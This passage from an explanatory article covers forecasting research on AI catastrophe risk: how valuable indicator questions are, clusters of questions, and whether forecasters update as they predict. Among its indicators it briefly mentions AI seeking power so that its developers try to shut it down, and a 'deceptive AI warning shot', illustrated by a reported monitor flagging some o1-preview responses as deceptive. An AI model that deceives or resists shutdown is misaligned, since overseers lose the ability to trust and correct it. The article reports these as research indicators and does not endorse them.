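Six questions, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% from 2023 to 2030, had no value to the median person in either group. Anyone could settle the growth question from official statistics, but participants thought such growth had happened before and had little to do with catastrophe. A planner concerned about jobs or tax revenue might find the same question very useful, so an indicator's value depends on the distant question it is meant to inform.

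Small changes can even reverse an indicator's effect. Rosenberg and colleagues asked twice about "escalating warning shots", in which AI kills growing numbers of people in two separate events. The concerned group's median risk was 23% in both versions if this didn't happen. If it did, the median was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version. A disaster is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten governments into acting. In a reply to a reader, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that the concerned group expected deaths to provoke a stronger response than people losing access to money or votes would.

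### Clusters of questions

Several indicators together might settle more than any one of them alone, an idea Tetlock and Gardner proposed in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*. A forecast of how the tension over North Korea will end is hard to score, but people can forecast whether North Korea will test another bomb, refuse talks or fire on a South Korean ship. The more of these events happen, the more likely a bad ending becomes. Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic later applied the idea to scenario planning in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Planners would write several scenarios and attach to each a cluster of questions whose answers would show early whether the world was heading that way.

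Suppose a planner gives a fast-AI scenario a 20% chance and chooses five questions. Each has a 60% chance of a "yes" if AI is on the fast path and a 30% chance if it isn't. A "yes" to one question, taken alone, raises the probability of the fast path from 20% to 33%. Four "yes" answers out of five raise it to 70%, and five raise it to 89%. These figures assume that the answers are independent once the path is known. If all five questions always had the same answer, five "yes" answers would raise the probability only to 33%. A set of questions about AI should therefore cover chip supply, regulation and business adoption as well as benchmarks.

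McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of the superforecasters about every combination of four indicators: AI shutting people out, AI killing over a million people, AI seeking power so that its developers try to shut it down, and experts concluding that pathogens able to cause extinction are feasible. The superforecasters' average risk estimate would be 10.7 times as high if all four happened and about a third as high if none did. Four indicators require forecasts for 16 combinations, but ten would require 1,024. The adversarial project didn't ask about combinations, so nobody knows how much closer its indicators, taken together, would bring the two groups.

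### Whether people update as they predict

These studies depend on people's predictions of their own reactions, which are not very stable. Superforecasters gave one-minute ratings and then, two months later, longer ones. For questions due by 2030, the quick ratings barely predicted the longer ones (correlation 0.03). The person whose answers later achieved 25% of the maximum had scored 1.8% on the same question in the quick round. Every superforecaster rated the question about deep learning revenue as worthless in that round, yet it later ranked second among those due by 2030. With so few people, McCaslin and colleagues also found no statistically significant differences between individual questions.

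Forecasts also changed for reasons that weren't on the list. When McCaslin and colleagues surveyed the superforecasters again in early 2024, two of the seven who replied had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, although no indicator was due yet. They may have changed their minds because of recent events or because they had thought through the combinations. In the adversarial project, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4.

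Some of the indicators now seem to have happened. One was a "deceptive AI warning shot" by 2030, which the superforecasters gave a 32% chance and the experts 66%. One way to meet its criteria is for a leading AI company to report publicly that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that a monitor had flagged about 0.8% of its o1-preview model's responses as deceptive, which seems to fit. The superforecasters had said on average that such an event would roughly triple their risk estimate, but they may have imagined something worse than misleading answers in a chat. The expert behind the question certainly had something worse in mind, an AI that did something bad after release and an investigation that ruled out a mistake. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a sceptic may expect most "yes" answers to be harmless technicalities, while a worried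 person imagines an AI resisting a government.

Participants in the adversarial project also forecast whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. In autumn 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. Both groups had said that such a success would barely change their risk forecasts. An advance in AI can therefore surprise people without being a useful indicator of catastrophe. The question about deep learning revenue is still open, but AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the doubling every two years that the question requires.

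In the 2022 tournament, people's near-term accuracy wasn't related to their views of long-term risk, so waiting until 2030 and trusting whichever group forecast it better may not be reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute says it doesn't know how much weight such a result should carry.

A more direct test is to record how much forecasters say an answer would change their forecast, then ask for the forecast again once the answer is known. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this from 2030, and the institute has also tried it on baseball games, which resolve much sooner. Suppose the indicator happens for the forecaster who gave it a 20% chance and said it would move their risk estimate from 4% to 10%. If nothing else has changed and they move only to 5%, the question was worth about 0.2% of the maximum to them, not the 5.6% implied by their prediction.
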